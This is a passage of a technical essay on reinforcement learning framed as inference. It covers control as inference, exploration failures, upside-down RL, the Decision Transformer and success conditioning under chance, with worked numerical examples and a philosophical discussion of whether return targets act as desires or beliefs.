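| Marginal MAP | The best fixed list of actions, averaging over what the world might do | Café |
| Planning | The best policy, which can react to each new state | Café |

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write each type of inference as a maximisation of two terms. The first measures how well a distribution over trajectories fits the rewards and the world's dynamics, and is the same for all four types. The second is an entropy term that differs between types. For planning, it includes the randomness of the world's transitions but not the randomness of the agent's choices. They conclude that none of the earlier methods they review performs exactly this kind of inference. For example, Attias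 used MAP inference, and Levine used MAP inference for standard planning and marginal inference for the maximum-entropy version.

In a deterministic world, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same answer. When outcomes are partly random, an agent with a fixed list of actions can't respond to surprises. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task in which an agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react to its environment. A planner based on marginal MAP did so and earned a reward of 0.33, while their own planner kept its ability to react and earned 1. On 5,000 small random problems, their approximate planning method did best when the dynamics were very random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP beat it when the dynamics were nearly deterministic.

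Later papers express the difference as a correction to the variational free energy. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) rewrites the planning objective in this form, and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction is a penalty equal to the entropy of the policy. Leaving out a constant, the free energy of the coffee drinker's inferred policy is 0.70, and that of always having coffee at the café is 1.5. Lower is better, so plain inference favours the inferred policy. The penalty of 1.11 raises that policy's score to 1.80 but adds nothing to the café plan, which now has the lower score. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) also treats this correction as necessary for proper planning over policies.

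*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) uses no optimality variables. It gives each complete policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, and the agent draws a policy from that distribution and follows it. In the coffee example, this also sends the agent to the kitchen 54% of the time. The methods give different results when an agent can face the same choice more than once. In one of Tolpin's examples, one action earns 1 and ends the episode, while the other earns nothing and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the same choice. Tolpin's agent takes the reward 73% of the time. The maximum-entropy agent takes it only 55% of the time, because returning lets it choose at random again and so collect more entropy.

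These results weaken the claim that wanting is a kind of observing. Tolpin's method has no imaginary observation, so such an observation is only one way to include a preference in the calculation. Conditioning on success also does not select the best plan by itself. The designer has to specify which variables the agent controls and then maximise over policies, or add a correction that has the same effect. A defender could reply that real agents behave somewhat randomly and that the maximum-entropy policy describes them better. Even if that is true, it supports a theory about how agents choose, and the rewards in that theory still function as desires.

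### Ignoring what the agent doesn't know

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how its world works. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that control as inference can fail badly when the agent has to learn this, because it ignores the agent's uncertainty.

In their simplest example, an agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives either 2 or −2, and the agent considers these equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. If the agent will be choosing many times, it should try action 2 once. In the worst case it receives −2 instead of 1, a loss of 3, and in the best case it can receive 2 every time from then on.

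Control as inference, as O'Donoghue and colleagues present it, weights each action by exp(β × expected reward), where β is now a number that scales the rewards. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, so its weight is 1. With 100 actions and β = 1, each of the others has a weight of about 2.7, and the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 attempts. With β = 10, it tries action 2 about once in two million attempts.

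Levine lists a natural exploration strategy among the benefits of the framework, and the entropy term does make the agent try different things. But its random choices don't depend on what it could learn from them. The agent is more likely to choose any one of the 99 actions with known rewards than the only action worth investigating.

Thompson sampling, an older method, avoids this. The agent picks a possible world at random, with the probability it assigns to that world, and does whatever would be best there. In this problem, it tries action 2 half the time until it learns the answer. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure each method by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start. The average regret is 1.5 for the best possible method and 2 for Thompson sampling, but for control as inference it grows at least in proportion to the number of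 actions.

Their repair is K-learning, which changes the order of two operations. Control as inference averages over the agent's uncertainty and then takes the exponential. K-learning takes the exponential first:

Control as inference: weight(a) = exp(β × E[Q(a)])

K-learning: weight(a) = E[exp(β × Q(a))]

Q(a) is the best return the agent could get after taking action a, and E averages over the worlds the agent thinks possible. With β = 1, action 2 has a weight of (e² + e⁻²) / 2, or about 3.8, which is more than any other action's. With β = 10, the agent chooses action 2 99% of the time. If action 2 gives a reward of −2, the agent is no longer uncertain and the action loses its advantage. In longer problems, where this average is hard to calculate, K-learning adds to each action's expected reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action. K-learning's average regret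 in the example is at most 2.2.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time, going left or right. The only prize is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by going right at every step. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, so the agent learns to go left until it finds the prize. With 20 rows, an agent moving at random would find the prize about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning, a standard control-as-inference algorithm, did not. Versions with neural networks showed the same pattern.

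O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that control as inference performs very well when exploration is not the main difficulty. Their criticism shows that the "probability of optimality" is not the agent's belief, in the ordinary sense, about which action is optimal. In the 100-action example, the agent believes there is a 50% chance that action 2 is the best, while control as inference with β = 1 gives that action a posterior probability of 0.4%. Thompson sampling directly uses the agent's belief, which should move to 0 or 1 after one trial of the action.

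The planning correction does not make an agent seek information either. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), an agent whose objective had only that correction succeeded in 52% of 200 episodes in a two-armed T-maze, about what guessing would achieve. Active inference addresses this by adding terms that reward information.

### Applying the four tests

Contrary evidence does not change the observation O = 1. Suppose the coffee drinker walks to the café and finds it closed. The agent revises its world model, but the designer enters O = 1 again for the next plan, and would do so after a thousand failures. Bayesian programs never revise any observation, including the observation that the tin looked empty. But the state of the tin affected what the agent saw, whereas nothing in the world could have made O equal 0.

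O = 1 is not a forecast either. Even if the agent follows its best plan, the probability in the model that both steps come out "yes" is only 0.22. Lowering every reward by 1 reduces this to 0.03 without changing the policy.

The designer can change the goal without changing the world model. To turn the coffee drinker into a tea drinker, the designer swaps the rewards for the two orders at the café without changing any prediction about the building. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Adamiat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in a program that drives a simulated car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb straight to the goal, so the car must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. One part of the model describes how the car moves, and another holds the observations the designer wants. The program finds the detour because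 its description of the car and the hills is accurate and doesn't change with the goal.

The agent also needs to condition on O = 1 to rank actions. Without it, the posterior over actions is the same as the prior, and the coffee drinker is equally likely to walk to the kitchen or the café. The agent doesn't learn O = 1 by any rule, because the designer stipulates it. O = 1 therefore behaves like a desire by all four tests.

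However, O = 1 can't be the whole of the desire, because it is the same for the coffee drinker and the tea drinker. Their desires differ only in the function p(O = 1 | s, a), which gives the probability of success after each action. That function looks more like a belief, and an agent that doesn't know the rewards can learn them from evidence, as O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent does when it tries action 2. Someone who thinks that desires are beliefs about what is good could take this learning as support, although the agent learns only how much reward an action brings. The designer chose the rule that more reward makes success more probable, and no evidence could count against that rule because the agent never observes O.

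## Return-conditioned policies: the goal as an input to the model

A return-conditioned policy replaces the imaginary observation of success with the recorded return from each of the agent's past episodes. After training, the user enters the return they want.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning programs take an action as input and predict the reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed swapping the two, so that the program takes a reward as input and produces an action. The input is a command such as "get this much reward within this much time", and the program learns to carry out commands from its past episodes. Suppose it collected a total reward of 5 between step 3 and step 10 of an episode. Whatever it was trying to do at the time, its action at step 3 is an example of how to collect 5 in seven steps from that state. Every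 pair of time steps provides an example like this, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a working algorithm. Their model gives the probability of each action, given the state, the desired return and the number of steps left. In a very small world, we could calculate this probability by taking all the recorded stretches that began in that state and earned that return in that many steps, and finding the fraction that began with that action. In one of their examples, action 1 earns 2 but leads to a state where the next step loses 1, while action 2 earns 1 and ends the episode. The model should therefore choose action 2 if the command is to earn 1 in one step, and action 1 if the command is to earn 1 in two steps.

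In larger worlds, few recorded stretches match a command exactly, so Srivastava and colleagues train a neural network to generalise from similar ones. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024), a random forest (a collection of decision trees) can replace the neural network.

The algorithm alternates between training on past episodes and collecting new ones with ambitious commands. To choose a command, Srivastava and colleagues take the best episodes so far and ask for a return between their average return and one standard deviation above it. After each step, the program lowers the desired return by the reward it received and the remaining time by one step. Schmidhuber also suggested the bolder rule of asking for twice the highest reward the agent has ever achieved.

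The method beat two standard algorithms at dodging fireballs in a video game, did worse than one of them at landing a simulated spacecraft, and was slow to learn to balance a double pendulum. When the experimenters withheld all rewards until the end of each episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed, while the upside-down agents kept much of their performance. A trained spacecraft agent could also land poorly when commanded to. Across a range of commands, the correlation between the return requested and the return obtained was about 0.98.

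### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a similar idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't collect more. They used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. They wrote each episode as

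R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where Rₜ is the return-to-go, meaning the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. The model receives the most recent steps and predicts the action at each one. Its training loss measures only how far the predicted actions are from the recorded ones, using the squared error for continuous actions and the negative log probability for discrete ones. A model that accurately predicts the actions in a terrible episode gets just as much credit as one that accurately predicts the actions in a good episode.

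To use the model, a user enters a target return and the starting state, and the model predicts an action. After the agent carries out the action, the program subtracts the reward from the target, and the model predicts the next action from the new state and target.

Suppose we have records of 100 of the coffee drinker's mornings, with the same rewards as before:

| Morning | Number | Return | Return-to-go after the walk |
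|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, filter | 60 | −2 | −1 |
| Kitchen, press | 20 | −2 | −1 |
| Café, coffee | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Café, tea | 10 | −5.5 | −4 |

If the user asks for a return of −1.5, the only recorded mornings with that return began with a walk to the café, so the agent goes there. The walk gives a reward of −1.5, which leaves a target of 0, and the agent orders coffee. This is the best plan, even though the agent followed it on only a tenth of the recorded mornings.

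### The formula for the policy

Let β be the behaviour policy, the one that produced the records. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for target g is the conditional probability P(a | s, g) under β. Bayes' rule then gives

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to analyse the whole family of methods. P(g | s, a) is the probability that the behaviour policy goes on to collect return g after taking action a in state s. For a target return of −1.5, the formula gives the café a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1 and the kitchen a probability of 0.8 × 0 / 0.1 = 0.

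Control as inference uses the same calculation, with the probability of success in place of the probability of a return and random actions in place of β. The starting policy matters when several actions satisfy the request. If the user asks for −2, the agent goes to the kitchen, where the filter and the press both meet the remaining target of −1. The formula then leaves β unchanged, so the agent uses the filter 75% of the time, as it did in the past.

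*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the formula with probability densities and lets g be a list of returns, so a user can set targets for several objectives at once.

### Who prefers the higher return?

The user could also ask for −5.5. The agent would then walk to the café and order tea, which gives the lowest return of any recorded morning, and the model would be working as intended. Nothing in the formula ranks −1.5 above −5.5. If an engineer reversed the sign of every reward and retrained the model, it would learn to associate the same actions with the relabelled returns. The user would have to ask for 1.5 instead of −1.5 to get the same behaviour, but the formula still wouldn't rank one return above another.

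*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a worker that carries out commands and a manager that chooses commands that maximise the return. On this description, the preference for high returns belongs to the manager.

Their experiments show that the worker can still end up with some preference. They gave it six levers, which paid 1 to 6, and trained it to follow the commands "exactly", "more than" and "less than". A command to earn less than 5 permits any of the first four levers, but the worker mostly chose the fourth. Ashley and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suspect that training filled the worker's memory with high-paying choices, because they kept commanding higher returns and stored only the latest 100 episodes. In a pole-balancing task with unlimited memory, "less than" commands instead produced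 returns far below the limit.

This can happen because, in the formula, β determines which option the worker takes whenever a command leaves several open. A worker that learns from an ambitious agent's records will therefore inherit some of that agent's ambition. Srivastava and colleagues use this effect deliberately by training only on the best episodes.

### How the early results held up

Chen and colleagues mainly compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the return from each action and keeps its estimates low to avoid overrating actions that are rare in the data. On nine datasets of simulated robots learning to walk and run, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, though CQL's scores came from an earlier paper. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) ran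 CQL themselves on updated versions of the datasets, and it averaged 80.6.

The Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage when rewards came late. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 10,000 episodes of random behaviour, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL. But a model that imitated only the successful episodes, with no target return, succeeded 95.1% of the time. Imitating the best tenth of the data also matched the Decision Transformer across eight robot datasets, with an average score of 56.7 against the Decision Transformer's 56.1. The target return seems to have been most useful when data were scarce. When only 1% of the available data was used for the Atari game Pong, the Decision Transformer scored 106.1 and imitating the best tenth scored 2.5, which suggests that the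 Decision Transformer also learned from the weaker episodes.

To test whether the transformer was necessary, Emmons and colleagues replaced it with a network of two hidden layers that received only the current state and the target. On twelve robot datasets, this network averaged 54.7 against the transformer's 57.0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes this as evidence that conditioning on the return accounts for most of the performance. The history seems to help in some settings, since the Decision Transformer's score in Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when Chen and colleagues removed it. But *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the model needs only the latest return-to-go, and finds that including the earlier ones worsens performance.

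Changing the type of request mattered more than changing the network. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, Emmons and colleagues' model averaged 25.6 when given a return and 53.5 when given a location. On a set of kitchen tasks, the scores were 1.0 and 54.0, respectively. A location specifies which state to reach, whereas a return of 1 specifies only that the episode went well.

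### Conditions for finding the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has three conditions:

1. From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least α.
2. At each step, the world departs from a deterministic rule with probability at most ε.
3. The target falls by exactly the reward received.

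The average return then falls short of the average target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a deterministic world, ε is 0 and the agent gets exactly the return the user asks for, if the behaviour policy had some chance of getting it. If the user asks for the highest achievable return, the policy is optimal. The guarantee weakens quickly when outcomes depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines this failure in detail.

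Even in a deterministic world, the user has to know which return to ask for, and the data have to contain it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which meeting the second requirement takes a very large amount of data. An agent first chooses between two branches. The better branch gives a reward of 1 for an action that the behaviour policy rarely takes, and the worse branch gives 0.5 for an action that it takes half the time. A modest return is more likely to have come from the worse branch, so asking for one makes the agent favour that branch. Only returns above H/2, where H is the number of steps, point to the better branch, and their probability is at most 10^(−H/2). With 20 steps, we would expect such a return at most once in ten billion episodes.

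Dynamic programming avoids this problem by calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It needs examples of the individual steps but not of a complete successful episode. Suppose the coffee drinker always ordered tea after walking from its desk to the café, but on some days started at the café and ordered coffee. Dynamic programming can combine the penalty for the walk with the value of the coffee. A return-conditioned model has no example to imitate, because no recorded morning began at the desk and earned −1.5. Researchers call combining episodes in this way "stitching", and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned models can fail at it even with infinite data.

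Their experiments found the same weaknesses in neural networks. In one task, a moving point earned a reward of 1 in a central goal region and −1 in a ring around it. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so few if any recorded episodes had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal. Dynamic programming performed best on most of the standard datasets, but the Decision Transformer did on one with only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen.

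### Asking for more than the data contain

No recorded morning had a return of −1, so P(g | s) is zero for that target and the formula gives 0/0. A neural network will still produce an action, but its training doesn't constrain which one. Chen and colleagues found that their model could sometimes beat the best recorded episode, as in the Atari game Seaquest. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) reports a simple test in which the Decision Transformer had trouble finding better actions than those in its data, and concludes that the model needs a separate estimate of each action's value to find them.

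A model can also miss a target return that lies between those in the data. Emmons and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of episodes from a mediocre walker and an expert one. When they asked for a return of 100 they got about 70, and when they asked for 110 they got about 105. The model had learned to imitate either walker but couldn't produce anything in between. They therefore tuned the target for each task, which normally requires trying different values in the real environment.

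*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users generally set the initial target above the highest theoretically possible return. This makes it hard to interpret the target as an expectation. The user knows the agent will not achieve it, and enters it because high targets tend to produce good behaviour.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the "central limitation" of the approach and covers several variants meant to overcome it. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that repeated training with upside-down reinforcement learning converges to optimal policies in deterministic environments. They also give conditions under which it remains nearly optimal when the environment is slightly random. The Decision Transformer corresponds to only one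 round of this training.

### What imitating success optimises

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studies what a single round of success conditioning achieves when it doesn't find the best policy. Each episode either succeeds or fails, and the new policy imitates the actions that the behaviour policy took in successful episodes.

Let V(s) be the probability that the behaviour policy succeeds from state s, and Q(s, a) the probability that it succeeds after taking action a there. The advantage of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Putting success in place of the target return g gives the new policy:

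π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s) = β(a | s) × (1 + A(s, a) / V(s))

An action that makes success 20% more likely than average therefore becomes 20% more common.

Russo proves that this policy solves a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest improvement while limiting how far the policy can move. The quantity it maximises is

L(π) = Σ d(s) × Σ π(a | s) × A(s, a)

where the first sum runs over states, the second runs over actions, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the behaviour policy. L estimates how much the new policy raises the success rate, ignoring the fact that it may visit different states. That is a good approximation only for small changes, hence the limit:

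Σ d₊(s) × χ²(π ‖ β) ≤ Σ d₊(s) × I(s)

Here d₊(s) is the expected number of visits to s in successful episodes. The chi-squared divergence measures the change in policy at each state, and I(s), which Russo calls action-influence, measures how much the choice of action affects success there:

χ²(π ‖ β) = Σ β(a | s) × (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)²

I(s) = Σ β(a | s) × (A(s, a) / V(s))²

To prove this, let x be the relative change in an action's probability, π/β − 1, and let y be its relative advantage, A/V. Take averages over states in proportion to d₊ and over actions in proportion to β. Then L is proportional to the average of xy, and the limit requires the average of x² to be no greater than the average of y². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of xy can't exceed the square root of the product of those two averages, so it can't exceed the average of y². It reaches this maximum when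 x equals y, which is the case for π₊.

The relative advantage of the new policy, the chi-squared change and the action-influence are therefore equal at every state. The actual probability of success from each state rises by at least the fraction I(s), so exact success conditioning never makes the policy worse, and when it fails, the policy has barely changed.

Russo illustrates this with a choice between two arms of a slot machine, which succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy picks each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. Of its successes, 49.5% come from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so those become the new probabilities. The success rate rises to

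0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

Always choosing the second arm would give 0.505, so success conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. The action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement of 0.00005 / 0.5. If the arms had succeeded with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, one round would have raised the success rate from 0.5 to 0.82. Repeating the process also helps, but with Russo's arms the agent would need 230 rounds to choose the better one 99% of the time.

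The theorem also covers graded returns if we rescale them to between 0 and 1 and treat each as the probability that the episode counts as a success, much as Cooper did with the values in influence diagrams. Engineers more often count every return above some threshold as a success, which can speed up improvement but can also make the policy worse when high returns come from luck.

The preference is in the labels for success and failure, which the engineer chooses before the model makes any predictions. The theorem holds for any yes-or-no outcome, so if the engineer swapped the labels, the same procedure would make failure more likely, with the same guarantee. This counts against reading the theorem as support for the view that wanting is a kind of expecting, even though a model that only predicts actions solves an optimisation problem.

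### Applying the four tests to the network and the command

| Test | Network | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Does it yield to contrary evidence? | Yes. New records change its predictions when engineers retrain it. | No. Disappointing rewards don't reduce the total requested. |
| Can it vary while the world model stays fixed? | Partly. It also depends on the habits in the data. | Yes. The user can enter a different number without changing the network. |
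| Does it rank actions? | Only by how common they were, unless it receives a command. | Yes, in combination with the network. |
| By what rule does the agent learn it? | By predicting recorded actions. | The user sets it, or a program calculates it from past returns. |

The network mostly behaves like a belief about the world, but it also reflects people's preferences. Two networks trained on people in the same building could differ only because one group preferred the press to the filter. The returns in the records also depend on someone's preferences. In a tea drinker's records, a morning with tea would have a higher return than one with coffee, so the same command would send an agent trained on those records and one trained on a coffee drinker's records to different drinks.

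The command mostly behaves like a desire. The target changes during an episode only to keep the total requested return the same. If rain changes the reward for walking to the café from −1.5 to −2, a target of −1.5 becomes 0.5 after the walk, and it stays there even though no drink can provide that much. Srivastava and colleagues reduced this problem when they tested their agents by capping the remaining target at an estimate of the highest achievable return. They also based their commands on past returns, so the commands reflected evidence about what was achievable. People adjust their ambitions to such evidence too, and an ambition adjusted in this way can still differ from a forecast.

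In training, the return input records what happened, like the detective's list in Anscombe's story, but when the agent acts, it holds a request, like the shopper's list. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses separate symbols for the recorded and requested returns to avoid confusion. The network processes both in the same way, so someone who thinks desires are expectations could say that the agent acts because it takes the requested return as a fact about its future.

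We can test this by giving the agent a target that it really does expect. Suppose that before each action, it draws a target from an accurate forecast of the behaviour policy's returns. The probability of each action is then

Σ P(g | s) × π(a | s, g) = β(a | s)

where the sum runs over possible returns. The coffee drinker would draw −2 on 80% of mornings and −1.5 or −5.5 on 10% each, so it would go to the kitchen 80% of the time, as it always has. Conditioning on what it expects only reproduces its habits. To improve on them, somebody has to replace the forecast with something more favourable. Chen and colleagues did this in a demonstration where a model learned from random walks on a network of points. The model generated its own target returns, and it found the shortest paths once they had added a prior that favoured high ones.

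## Conditioning on success in a world with chance

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always gives a return of −5. The gamble gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −20 otherwise, so its average return is −18. The behaviour policy picked each half the time, for an average return of −11.5. An engineer trains a return-conditioned policy on unlimited records of the behaviour policy's choices.

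If the user asks for a return of 0, the agent will always gamble, because every recorded episode with that return was a gamble. Its chance of getting 0 rises from 0.05 to 0.1, but its average return falls from −11.5 to −18. More data wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the records as well as possible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee for return-conditioned policies doesn't rule this out, because with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it allows a shortfall of 0.1 × (1/0.05 + 2) = 2.2, more than twice the whole range.

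### Luck in the posterior

Control as inference makes the same mistake. If both actions are equally probable beforehand, conditioning on the optimality variable gives these results:

| Action and outcome | Prior | exp(return) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 6.3% |
| Gamble, win | 0.05 | 1 | 93.7% |
| Gamble, lose | 0.45 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002% |

The agent gambles 94% of the time, and the last two rows show why. Given that the agent gambles, the posterior probability of losing is about one in 54 million, although the true probability is 0.9. Conditioning on success revises the model's probabilities for everything it hasn't observed, including both the agent's action and its luck.

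Someone who learned that an episode had succeeded would be right to infer that the agent had probably gambled and had almost certainly won. The problem arises when the agent uses this inference as a plan, because it can copy the action but not the win. As Russo writes, success conditioning "imitates those actions, but cannot re-create the luck".

Levine describes the exact posterior as belonging to an agent that thinks it can influence the world's dynamics, at a price that depends on how far it departs from the true ones. We can calculate the price with a standard identity, where p is the true distribution of outcomes and q is any other:

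log E[exp(r)] = max over q of ( E_q[r] − KL(q ‖ p) )

Raising the chance of winning from 0.1 to 1 adds a divergence penalty of log 10, or 2.3. The agent then expects a reward of 0, so the gamble scores −2.3, which is higher than the safe action's −5.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse, although it brought the agent closer to the best plan in the deterministic coffee example. Here, the agent gambles 27% of the time at a temperature of 10, 94% at 1, and practically always at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, exact inference ranks actions by their best possible outcomes, however improbable.

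### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair approximates the posterior by variational inference, using only trajectory distributions of the form

q(trajectory) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities, and the search can change only the policy π. The dynamics then cancel out of the KL divergence, which leaves the expected return plus the policy's entropy as the quantity to maximise. For a single choice, the best policy weights each action by the exponential of its expected return:

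Safe action: exp(−5) = 0.0067

Gamble: exp(−18) = 0.000000015

The gamble's probability falls from 94% to about two in a million.

In longer problems, the repair changes how the agent values an action. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state s′, measured on a logarithmic scale:

Exact inference: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

Fixed dynamics: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The first formula lets one excellent next state dominate many terrible ones. The second averages over them, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

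K-learning, O'Donoghue and colleagues' fix for agents that don't account for their own uncertainty, deliberately takes an average of exponentials like the one in the first formula. The resulting optimism is useful there because the agent is uncertain about a fixed fact, which one trial settles. But an agent that already knows the odds of a gamble learns nothing from losing, and the odds will be the same next time. To tell whether optimism is worthwhile, an agent therefore has to distinguish what it doesn't know from what nobody could know in advance.

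The repair also weakens the idea that planning is just inference. In the gamble example, the log probability of success is −2.93. The best lower bound that a policy can achieve with fixed dynamics is −5.69, which leaves a divergence of 2.76 from the posterior. A larger gap normally means a worse approximation, and we would try to close it, but closing this one would bring back the gambling. Levine admits that the fix seems slightly unsatisfying because it departs from the original framework, then shows that it is a recognised kind of approximate inference. That is true, but the rules of inference don't require fixed dynamics. The designer adds that constraint because the agent can't change the dynamics.

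### Return thresholds as proxy goals

The agent conditioned on a return of 0 gets −18. This is consistent with Russo's theorem that success conditioning never makes success less likely, because conditioning doubled the chance of the chosen event. But the user cared about the average return, so they had chosen the wrong event.

Russo analyses this mismatch by treating any handmade definition of success as a proxy for the true objective. The faithful definition is the one that extends the theorem to graded returns, by treating each rescaled return as a probability of success. In the gamble example, the safe action succeeds with probability 0.75 and the gamble with probability 0.1. One round of success conditioning with this definition and with two thresholds gives the following results:

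| Definition of success | Probability of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rescaling | 88% | −6.5 |
| Return of −5 or more | 91% | −6.2 |
| Return above −5 | 0% | −18 |

The moderate threshold performs slightly better than the faithful definition because it separates the two actions more sharply. Raising the threshold just past −5 reverses which action is preferred.

Russo proves a formula that covers both effects. At any state, the improvement from the proxy, divided by the improvement from the faithful definition, equals

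√( proxy action-influence / true action-influence ) × correlation

The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions. The formula gives 1.07 × 1 for the moderate threshold and 1.31 × (−1) for the high one, so the high threshold changes the policy more, but in the wrong direction.

The switch can be more gradual. Russo also simulated a slot machine with 100 arms. One arm paid 0.9 on average, with little variation, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often paid close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds selected the good arm and performed much better than the faithful definition. Very high thresholds favoured the volatile arms, and performance fell below that of the original policy.

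### Asking for an average outcome

Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's original proposal for upside-down reinforcement learning suggested using expected returns when the world is random. Expected returns are difficult to work out from records in which each episode has only one outcome.

*You Can't Count on Luck* first proves which requests a model can reliably fulfil. Conditioning on the request must not change the model's probabilities for what the world does next, given the history and the agent's actions. A request for a return of 0 fails this condition because it raises the probability that the gamble wins from 0.1 to 1. The request "an episode in which the agent gambled" would pass because the gamble still wins with probability 0.1 in those episodes.

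The paper's method, ESPER, finds suitable requests in three stages:

1. One neural network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, while another tries to predict the next state with the help of the cluster label. The first network incurs a penalty when the label helps the second, so it learns to remove information about luck. It also has to make the labels useful for predicting actions, which stops it from putting every episode in one cluster.
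2. ESPER calculates the average return of each cluster.
3. It trains a return-conditioned policy on those averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gamble example, each action would have its own cluster, with averages of −5 and −18. The recorded values would no longer include 0, so asking for the highest one, −5, would select the safe action.

ESPER was tested on three games, each with a maximum average score of 1. In the first, the player could take a certain reward of 1 or either of two gambles. A model that conditions on a reward of 1 chooses a bad gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, because that gamble also gives a reward of 1 half the time. The Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while ESPER and CQL both scored 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57, CQL 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. Increasing the data from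 5% of the five million recorded steps to all of them did not improve the Decision Transformer's score.

The third game was Connect Four, against an opponent that had a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column. Some of the recorded players always stacked their own pieces there, a reckless strategy that works only if the opponent fails to play there. ESPER scored 0.99. The paper gives two incompatible scores for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text, both lower than ESPER's.

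Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two very different strategies can have the same average return, in which case a model that conditions on the average will blend them. Their model conditions instead on a learned code z, which summarises how an episode went. They require that

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The code can therefore carry information about the agent's later actions, but it can't add any about rewards or transitions beyond what the history and current action provide. The method also needs a value function V(z) that predicts the average return for each code, because the codes themselves aren't scores. To act, the program samples many codes and uses the one with the highest V(z). Yang and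 colleagues prove that, with enough data and perfect training, the policy for each code achieves exactly the average return that V predicts.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on a slot machine with two arms. In one version, the better arm paid 90% of the time but the behaviour policy chose it only 10% of the time, while the other arm paid 10% of the time. Conditioning on a payout makes the two arms equally likely, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. This gives an average reward of 0.5, whereas their method came close to the best possible 0.9. On a grid of slippery ice, the methods performed similarly when the data came from a fairly good player. When 70% of the recorded moves were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, but their method still performed reasonably. Their method doesn't solve the problem of stitching.

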